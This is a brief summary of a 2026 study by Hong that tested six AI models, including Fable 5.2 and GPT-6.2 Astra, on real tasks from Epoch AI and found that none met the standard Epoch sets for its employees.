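In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.
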